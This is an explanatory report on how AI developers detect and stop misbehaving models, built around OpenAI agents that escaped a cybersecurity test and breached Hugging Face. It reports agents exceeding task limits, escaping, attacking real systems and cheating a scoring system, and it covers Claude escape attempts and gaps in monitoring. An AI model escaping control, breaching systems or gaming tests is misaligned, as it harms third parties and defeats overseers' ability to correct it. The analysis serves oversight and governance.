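OpenAI already had a suitable kind of monitor, an AI system that reads a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of misbehaviour. Before the breach, these monitors covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, because OpenAI thought those uses were the riskiest. They did not cover the tests in which the breach began. In Reason's terms, this gap was a latent condition, which resulted from OpenAI's understandable decision about where to focus its effort.

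Closing the gap takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the models being monitored. A research team short of computing power therefore has a reason to argue that its own tests are safe enough to exempt from monitoring.

The choice of test tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked on a task they could not solve, the more likely they were to go beyond its limits. Whoever set the tasks could therefore have reduced the risk without changing the network, for example by removing broken tasks or giving agents a way to stop.

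Independent investigators checked part of this account during six days of work for METR at OpenAI's premises, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), who works at Redwood Research, summarises the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate environments developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. A company that takes days to notice such behaviour will usually respond too late.

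However, the investigators studied how the agents behaved, and OpenAI limited their work on the incident to 7–13 July, which excludes the missed warnings of May and June. The account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The account is unflattering enough to be credible, but it may still leave out some mistakes.

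### Changes to the response plan

After the breach, OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure would set severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a concern, list more clearly which teams must respond, and specify who decides to pause the activity, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. OpenAI's earlier summary of the plan had not disclosed such details. The need to add or clarify them after the breach suggests that some were missing from the plan itself, at least for this kind of incident.

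OpenAI's monitoring now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and those on call may end the experiment. The company is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI described these changes. In that incident, the monitor and the reviewer performed well, but the next step failed.

### OpenAI's replay of the July breach

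OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that in this replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken as long to stop the tests as they did in September, the tests would have ended about three hours after the escape and more than 27 hours before the breach.

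This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and knew what the monitor had to find. The company acknowledged in August that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. A monitor tuned to one incident should do well on that incident. The replay can't show how it would do on a different one, or how many false alarms the same settings would produce in an ordinary week.

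The 30-hour figure probably counts from a later escape, not the first. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so an alert 30 minutes after that first escape would have given more than three days' warning. It's unclear whether the monitor would have caught the first escape.

The replay also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert. On 27 June they received an alert, correctly traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and let the test continue.

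### What Control Room changes

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops jobs. A researcher who starts a job must register it and receives a unique job number. Any job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses every further request from that job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead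 of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

The system addresses two weaknesses of the July response. A central register makes it harder to overlook a running job, and stopping a job no longer depends on code written by each research team. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests (engineers call this "failing closed"), so research that depends on it halts until the service returns. This prevents an attacker or a misbehaving model from gaining freedom by disabling the safeguard, but any fault in Control Room also interrupts a lot of expensive work. Researchers may be tempted to build workarounds, and OpenAI continuously checks for them.

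Control Room cannot undo what a model has already done. A job's other programs may keep running after the model behind them stops, and Control Room cannot retrieve information that has left the company. OpenAI's public services, including ChatGPT, have separate arrangements for shutting down models.

With Control Room in place, and the same alert and acknowledgement times, exposure in September would have been

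12 + 3 + *D* + 0.6 = 15.6 + *D* minutes,

where *D* is the time taken to decide and 0.6 minutes is the 35-second limit. The table gives the result under different assumptions about the decision.

| How the decision is made | Time to decide after acknowledgement | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders a stop at once | 0 minutes | about 16 minutes |
| Staff use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows after an alert | 27 minutes | about 43 minutes |
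| Staff take as long as the whole unexplained delay in September | 147 minutes | about 163 minutes |
| The monitor orders the stop itself when it raises the alert | none, and no wait for acknowledgement | about 13 minutes |

Control Room would have cut September's exposure from 162 minutes to about 16 if a faulty switch caused all of the delay, but would have made no difference if indecision or confusion caused all of it. Both probably contributed. In any case, the time people take to decide is now the largest unknown. Eliminating the 35-second delay would save about half a minute, while halving a 30-minute decision would save 15 minutes.

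Decisions can be delayed when the person on call is unsure who has the authority to order a stop, or hesitates to interrupt a costly training run for what could be a false alarm. A large number of alerts can also cause delay. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which have caused no harm outside the companies. If each of 10,000 alerts took one person 30 minutes to assess, the work would take 5,000 hours. Staff with that workload would have to dismiss many alerts quickly, and could dismiss a serious one.

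An automatic stop avoids this delay because the people who set the monitor's threshold decide in advance when a job stops, though setting it to miss fewer real problems also means more false alarms. OpenAI says it aims for fully automatic shutdown when problems are severe. Until then, a reasonable compromise would be to pause a job automatically on a severe alert and let a person decide whether it may continue, so that a slow decision delays research instead of prolonging the exposure.

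CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of Control Room's performance, and no figures on how often staff have used it or how many false alarms have led to a stop. OpenAI has also not published an independent assessment of whether jobs can bypass it. The 35-second limit is the company's own claim, and it covers only the stage that is easiest to measure. Times for all four stages, taken from real alerts and unannounced drills, would be much better evidence of whether OpenAI can now stop a model in time.

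### Anthropic's response to its own incidents

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real companies during security tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude had internet access and found three such incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. People who read a small sample of runs would almost certainly miss events this rare, so a developer has to search every run automatically.

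The two companies explained their incidents differently. OpenAI described its models' behaviour as misaligned and called the breach a "warning shot". Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure, since staff had misconfigured the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access when they did. This matters because a model that believes it is attacking a simulated company has not knowingly attacked a real one. In OpenAI's case, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal.

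When OpenAI had paused some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was narrower than OpenAI's September pause, which covered training, evaluations and tool use for all its most capable models. Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, according to Axios.

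A narrow response is sensible if the fault lay in the configuration of the tests. OpenAI's experience in early July shows the danger of settling on such an explanation too soon. It repaired a security fault, resumed testing two days later and lost control of its agents again within about a day. Some evidence also suggests that configuration is not the whole problem at Anthropic. In two new tests without safeguards, its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape or tamper with its environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that it had designed these tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. But OpenAI's agents also faced tasks that they could not solve by permitted means, even though nobody had intended this.

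## When to centralise decisions and when to delegate them

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the leaders who could presumably have halted the tests did not know about the message board that on-call staff had found. Other organisations that manage hazards face the same problem. Senior people can weigh risks across the whole organisation and coordinate its parts, while people closer to the work know more about it and can act sooner.

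The case for central authority is strongest where one team's decision changes the risk that another team faces. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reproduces an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Different people designed the ship and the harbour, managed cargo and passengers, set the timetable and ran the vessel, and none of them knew how their decisions affected the others. Similarly, one team at an AI company might give a model access to the web in the same week that another switches off a monitor because it raises too many false alarms. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, and only someone who knew about both would see the danger.

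### Formal and real authority

When a decision is moved up the hierarchy, a subordinate may still make it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses a superior and a subordinate who must choose a project but don't initially know which is best. Either can make an effort to find out. The superior has formal authority, so if she learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, and the subordinate's interests are close enough to hers, her best option is to approve whatever he proposes, since a blind choice could be worse. The subordinate then has what the paper calls real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, even though the formal right to decide remains with the superior.

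Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns the facts and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and *α* the fraction of that value that she can expect from his favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to decide for herself. The second covers the cases in which only he knows enough, so she approves his proposal. When she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each, *E* is small and most of the outcome depends on him. A release panel with one afternoon to read the documents has the same problem.

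The manager could investigate more, but then her subordinate would investigate less, because his research is of little use to him if she is likely to overrule him. For example, suppose that his chance of learning the facts is *e* = 0.8 × (1 − *E*), where *E* is her chance of learning them. If she never investigates, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them understands the decision. If she learns the facts 40% of the time, his chance of learning them falls to 48%, and the chance that at least one of them understands the decision falls to 69%. It returns to 80% only when she learns the facts 75% of the time. In this example, moderate supervision makes it less likely that anyone understands the decision than either close supervision or none.

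Closer supervision does improve behaviour where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of tax evasion and embezzlement. A developer can therefore check strictly whether staff have registered their jobs and kept their logs running. It should be more careful about second-guessing researchers whose task is to find dangers that nobody has yet described.

Subordinates may also hide information. In the same model, suppose the superior's favourite project would give the subordinate 30% of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If he has a 60% chance of learning enough to get his way while she remains uninformed, he does better by not helping her investigate. A product team whose bonuses depend on launch dates has a similar reason to tell a release panel as little as possible.

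Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible projects would harm the superior, she can protect herself against this by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules that project out. Developers can use safety cases in this way, by requiring the team that wants a release to prove that the release is safe. This works only if the panel can verify the evidence itself rather than trust a summary. Aghion and Tirole support their theory's predictions partly with casual observation, and say that only more thorough studies could be conclusive.

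### Perrow's dilemma

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, classifies systems by two properties. The book grew out of his analysis of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, processes are fast, follow a fixed order and have little slack, so a failure in one part soon spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

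The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains why systems that are both tightly coupled and complex are hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because failures spread quickly and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, while complexity requires local discretion, because only the operators can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once, and saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign. He found that risky systems usually had too much centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer.

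At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together, though operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what they had missed, which may have saved the rest of the reactor core.

A large computing cluster running many AI agents has both of Perrow's properties. In July, OpenAI's agents interacted in ways nobody had planned, and someone had to read their messages closely to understand what they were doing. But stopping them all required authority over tests and services that several teams shared.

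Perrow's partial answer, in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), was to split such systems into units connected by monitored links and accept the loss of efficiency. Air traffic control already works somewhat like this. Dulac and colleagues describe how controllers divide the sky into sectors, strictly limit how aircraft pass between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An AI developer could similarly run its agents in small groups that share no services. The staff responsible for one group could then stop it without consulting anyone else, and a failure would have fewer ways to spread while they decided.

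### Authority that shifts with conditions

Some researchers reply to Perrow that an organisation can be centralised at one moment and decentralised the next. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied American aircraft carriers, which have a steep hierarchy on paper. In practice, officers from many units plan the next day's flights by arguing and negotiating, and appeal to a superior only when they cannot agree. During flight operations, events move too quickly to consult the chain of command, and even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flights immediately if necessary. Superiors may later criticise his judgement, but they do not penalise him for being wrong and often congratulate him publicly if he is right.

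Fire services and other emergency responders use incident command. One commander directs the whole response and sets its strategy, while section chiefs run their own parts of it. The structure can grow or shrink with the emergency. US federal safety rules require a safety officer, who can immediately halt any task that endangers people. Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System* advises that the commander should not also be the safety officer. One reason to separate the roles is that a commander under pressure to finish a task is badly placed to judge whether it has become too dangerous.

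These arrangements fail if senior people hand over authority and then take it back informally. FireRescue1, a trade site for firefighters, describes officers who correct the commander over the radio, challenge the strategy in front of subordinates or give orders directly to crews. It also warns leaders against filling every post in the command structure whether or not it is needed, because this takes people away from fighting the fire. An AI company could make the same mistakes if five executives joined an incident's chat channel and each asked the engineer on call for an explanation.

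Dulac and colleagues doubt that aircraft carriers are a good model for riskier systems. They argue that carriers are simpler and more loosely coupled than they look, since crews in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft without serious consequences. They also point out that junior sailors can abort a landing but have no comparable power to order one. In a complex and tightly coupled system, they warn, people who act alone on local knowledge can cause an accident, as in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. This warning is a good argument against letting staff do whatever they think best, but a much weaker one against letting them stop an activity that is safe to stop.

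### The arithmetic of approval

A rule for combining several people's judgements can matter more than how good each judgement is. Suppose that five reviewers assess a model that is in fact unsafe. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can release the model, the chance of a wrong release is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

If a majority must approve it, at least three reviewers have to make the mistake together:

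(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86%.

If all five people must agree, the chance that they release an unsafe model is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. The chance is about 41,000 times as high under the loosest rule, which lets any one of them approve the release alone.

But reviewers at one company are unlikely to be independent. They may all read the same test report or know that the chief executive has promised a launch date. Suppose that a shared cause makes all five err in 5% of cases. If each errs independently in about 5.3% of the remaining cases, each still has a 10% chance of error overall. The table compares the results. The last column assumes that each reviewer also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model unsafe.

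| Who must approve the release | Unsafe model released, independent mistakes | Unsafe model released, with a shared cause | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 0.86% | 5.1% | 0.86% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

The shared cause makes a wrong release under unanimity 5,000 times as likely and almost eliminates unanimity's advantage over a majority vote. Unanimity still blocks 41% of safe models.

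Suppose one in ten models reaching the panel is unsafe. If the reviewers are independent, moving from a majority vote to unanimity prevents about 0.86 wrong releases per 1,000 models and blocks about 360 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong release does more than about 420 times as much harm as blocking a safe model. If the reviewers' errors have a shared cause, unanimity prevents only 0.13 wrong releases per 1,000, and a wrong release would have to do about 2,800 times as much harm to justify it. A catastrophic model could do more harm than that. But halving the shared cause of error, for example by having a second team run its own tests, would prevent about 2.5 wrong releases per 1,000 under a majority vote, roughly twenty times as many as moving to unanimity.

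Pressure during the meeting can also lead reviewers to make the same mistake. When a launch needs unanimous approval, a lone dissenter knows that she is the only obstacle, and so does everyone else in the room. Reviewers who record their judgements before hearing their colleagues' are less likely to give way. Requiring unanimity may also make each reviewer less careful, since four others could catch a mistake. If carelessness raised each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 10% to 30%, five independent reviewers would release 0.24% of unsafe models instead of 0.001%.

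The 41% in the first row is an example of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take an action alone, whether it happens depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. Even careful, well-meaning people will therefore act too often as a group, and more so as the group grows. With ten reviewers instead of five, the chance of a wrong release rises to 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the views of others who could act.

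The curse also applies between companies. If five developers each have a comparable unsafe model and a separate five-person panel that decides by majority, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 4.2%, even if all 25 reviewers are independent. A company can't remove this risk by improving its own voting rule.

### One person to stop, several to release

The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule for stopping, which is to let any one person do it. Suppose that five people are watching a training run and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing a real problem. If any one of them may stop the run, there is a 97% chance that someone will. If three must agree, the chance is 50%, and if all five must agree, it is 3%. Requiring agreement would also keep the team running the job in control while its superiors argued. Aghion and Tirole observe that subordinates gain real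 authority when several superiors must agree before intervening.

Letting anyone stop the run also means more mistaken stops. If each of five watchers wrongly stops it in 2% of weeks, a mistaken stop will happen in about 10% of weeks, or five times a year. If each stop lasts two hours, the developer loses about ten hours a year, which is far less harmful than missing half of the real problems.

These calculations lead to an asymmetric rule in which one person may stop an activity, but several must agree to release a model or resume work, because people can usually correct a mistaken stop but often can't undo a release. Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement, contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may act without prior approval and the superior can reverse the action later at some cost. This works well for stopping an activity but badly for releasing a model, since the reversal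 may come too late.

The rule is stricter for resuming a run because resuming exposes the company to the danger again. If any one of five managers could restart an unsafe run, a mistaken restart would be as likely as the release of an unsafe model by the reviewers in the first row of the table. Each time a team resubmits the same unsafe job, the panel could also approve it by mistake, so it should reopen a case only for new evidence.

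Requiring more people to approve a decision helps only if they bring relevant knowledge that the others lack. A larger panel would probably still have let OpenAI resume testing after the July outage, unless one of its members had known about the message board. A company could require anyone who handled an earlier alert about the same job to take part in the decision to resume.

However, stopping a model is not always safe. Hospitals and other customers may depend on it, and cutting the power to a compromised machine can destroy evidence that investigators need. In such cases, a company can let anyone on call impose a mild, reversible restriction and leave the decision to withdraw the model entirely to the owner of the contingency plan.

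### False alarms, fatigue and blame

An engineer who has the right to stop a run will also consider what happens to her if she is wrong. Let *L* be what a mistaken stop costs her personally and *G* what she gains from a correct one. If she thinks only of herself, she will stop the run when the probability of a real problem exceeds

*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

If she would gain as much from a correct stop (*G*) as she would lose from a mistaken one (*L*), she waits until she is more than 50% sure. If the company wants her to act on a 5% suspicion, *L* must be no more than one nineteenth of *G*. In practice *G* is often small, because nobody can see a disaster she has prevented. The company therefore has to reduce *L* almost to zero. The carriers' policy does this and also increases *G* through public praise.

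The carriers show that a strict hierarchy can have a rule letting junior sailors suspend flights, but they are weak evidence that the rule reduces accidents. Rochlin and colleagues followed two carriers under a total of four captains. They do not report how often junior sailors suspended flights, how often the sailors were right to do so, or what happened on ships without the rule. Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. The difficulty of the landings could explain this, so the accident rate does not show that the rule fails.

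Other sailors have stayed silent despite a duty to speak. In 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship, killing nine people. According to an account published by APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, the sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required it. Staff at a company may likewise fail to stop a run when a policy document gives them the authority to do so, especially if someone famous leads the run.

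Toyota limits the disruption from false alarms by stopping its assembly line in two steps. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line keeps moving to a fixed point, where it stops only if they have not solved the problem. Because a pull disrupts little, workers can use the cord on a slight suspicion. An AI developer should reverse the order, since an agent can do serious damage before a team leader arrives. The person who notices the problem would pause the job immediately, and a second person would check within minutes whether to escalate. Toyota also gets quicker feedback, because anyone can see a badly fitted door, whereas an AI developer may never find out whether the run it halted would have caused harm.

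Even false alarms that each do little harm cause trouble if there are too many of them. At the rate Anthropic found, about one incident in 47,000 test runs, a monitor that caught every real incident and wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary runs would raise about 470 false alarms for each real one. People who see hundreds of false alarms in a row start to expect the next one to be false and check it less carefully.

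Managers can make this fatigue worse by restarting stopped jobs within minutes without giving a reason. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, staff who expect superiors to overrule them have less incentive to find things out. A manager who overturns a stop should therefore explain what evidence changed the decision. The company should also count both mistaken stops and real problems that nobody stopped, since counting only mistaken stops would encourage people to do nothing.

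### Giving a monitor the power to stop

A developer with that many alarms has a good reason to let software stop a job. To avoid confusion like OpenAI's in September, the developer has to specify exactly how much authority the software has. It could be allowed only to alert a person, to stop a job unless a person objects within a set time, or to pause a job immediately and leave a person to decide whether to resume it.

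Keeping a person in charge of each stop may give that person less control than it seems to. An engineer with two minutes to decide and no information except an alert will tend to accept the monitor's recommendation, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. Real authority then belongs largely to whoever chose the monitor's threshold, perhaps months earlier and without any formal review. The company should apply the asymmetric rule to the threshold as well, so that one person can make the monitor stricter but several must agree to relax it. A research team that loses computing time whenever its jobs pause should not control the threshold alone.

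The same rule suggests that a monitor may pause a job but not restart it. The amount of work this delays depends mainly on how quickly people review the pauses. If each of the 470 false alarms holds up a job for ten minutes, the company loses about 78 hours of work for each real incident it catches. If each review takes two hours, it loses 940 hours. A developer that wants automatic stops has to pay for enough reviewers, or its researchers will soon demand a looser threshold.

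Using several monitors may not prevent shared mistakes, because monitors built on the same underlying model may all misclassify the same behaviour. If they are used to monitor that same model, they may also share its blind spots. A simple rule that pauses any job making unexpected network connections could add more protection than another monitor of the same kind, because the rule would probably fail under different conditions.

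Monitors are also most useful for violations that someone can describe in advance, such as using a stolen password. Perrow's complex failures begin with interactions that nobody foresaw, and the first sign may be a person noticing that something looks strange. Staff should therefore keep the right to stop a job even when the monitor has raised no alarm. Managers have to protect that right actively, because it is easy to ignore a worried engineer when the monitor has flagged nothing.

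## Who holds the power to release or stop a model in AI companies

At the leading AI developers, senior managers make the final decision on whether to release a model, and the staff who assess its dangers mostly advise them. The companies differ in who can overrule those managers and in how early the rules start to apply to a model.

### OpenAI's decision chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for a model that might cross a capability threshold. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level, or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts.

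If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes.

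The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. That person may reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk or decide without the group. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice. Company leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, but members who want to stay also need the leaders they advise to reappoint them.

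The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. The specialists closest to the evidence have no veto, and the framework gives the advisory group no right of appeal to the committee. It also does not require leadership to wait for the committee's approval. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so leadership would find it hard to hide a rejected warning from them.

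OpenAI's framework applies to important agents that only its staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Before large-scale internal use, a model at the High level for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI decides whether a model in development is risky enough to review, unless the model is Critical. The July breach of Hugging Face began in a research test, long before anyone had to decide on a release.

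OpenAI has since added earlier checks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release. However, the company says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment the framework covers.

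OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, call for approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his AI newsletter thezvi, welcomes these extra chances for someone to say no but would add the board and technical staff, so that approval does not rest with one level of management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They do not cover internal or external deployment.

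OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The delay matters because, in the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI released the model soon afterwards. It may have followed the substance of its rule, but a threshold is meant to settle safeguards in advance, and OpenAI announced these for a model it was about to sell.

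### Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Before Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026, the policy required the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. On a plain reading, the officer could block a release by refusing to agree, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do.

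How much a safety officer protects anyone depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder understands the technology and is harder to intimidate than a junior compliance officer, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who appoint members of Anthropic's board. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the plan in 2023 as the founders giving up control of the board to experts with only a limited financial interest in the company. The directors they choose can replace the chief executive, but the trustees don't approve releases themselves. This arrangement is useful if a company's leadership becomes reckless over several years, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

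In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. But they criticise the trust for operating almost entirely out of public view. Its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The exact terms have mattered more since 19 November 2026, when the company went public and gained many new shareholders.

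### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a threshold can go on general release only after a governance body judges its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named several councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous test result, including its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. Such a body can in principle block a release, but its members are company staff and Google can reorganise it. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In September 2025, DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large internal deployments.

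Mark Zuckerberg ranks above the senior staff in Meta's centralised review. He is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other directors cannot overrule him for long. xAI, now SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's company. Its 2025 framework assigned particular risks to named "risk owners" but did not create a separate body with the power to block a release.

The table compares the five companies. The entry for Anthropic describes its policy before the 2026 rewrite.

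| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee | Any employee can report a suspected breach; the advisory group has no formal appeal |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, most of whose members the trust now appoints | Staff can report a breach to the officer, or to a director if it concerns the officer |
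| Google DeepMind | Safety and research teams | An internal governance body | Google's management | No formal appeal known |
| Meta | Staff who assess risks for the central review | Senior managers | Mark Zuckerberg | No formal appeal known |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Management | Elon Musk | No formal appeal known |

Only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules let someone with a safety role block a release rather than advise against it, and at both companies management chooses that person. Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI could in theory overrule the chief executive, and OpenAI's directors fired theirs in 2023.

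### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. They did not need the investors' consent because a non-profit controlled OpenAI.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to lose money because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

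OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff. They gave employees little explanation, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. A board that plans to overrule a popular chief executive needs evidence it can show to the staff and someone ready to take over.

However, the crisis is an imperfect test of a safety veto. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Blocking one model would also give employees much less reason to resign than removing their chief executive did. The crisis does show how little a board may know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have been too late to veto it.

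A month after the crisis, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, leadership would make decisions about models and the board could veto them, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI also promised regular safety drills. The 2025 version kept the board's power to reverse decisions but gave drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attempts to defeat the safeguards.

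### The end of the Preparedness team

Under the 2023 arrangement, OpenAI's Preparedness team studied the dangerous abilities of new models and wrote the reports that release recommendations depended on. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in late July. OpenAI divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

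Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The breach of Hugging Face had happened earlier that month.

A company can reasonably spread such specialists across its teams, because a biologist who works alongside the engineers building a filter can influence it earlier than one who tests the finished product. But a separate team has people whose main job is to look for the worst outcomes, and a leader who can complain when others ignore its findings. Specialists who report to managers with products to ship may find it harder to insist on another week of tests. Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for a danger that combines several risks, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to escape control.

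After the reorganisation, the Safety Advisory Group could still formally make recommendations and Altman could still decide. But the group relies on tests run by other people, so changing who runs them could affect its advice more than changing the group's members.

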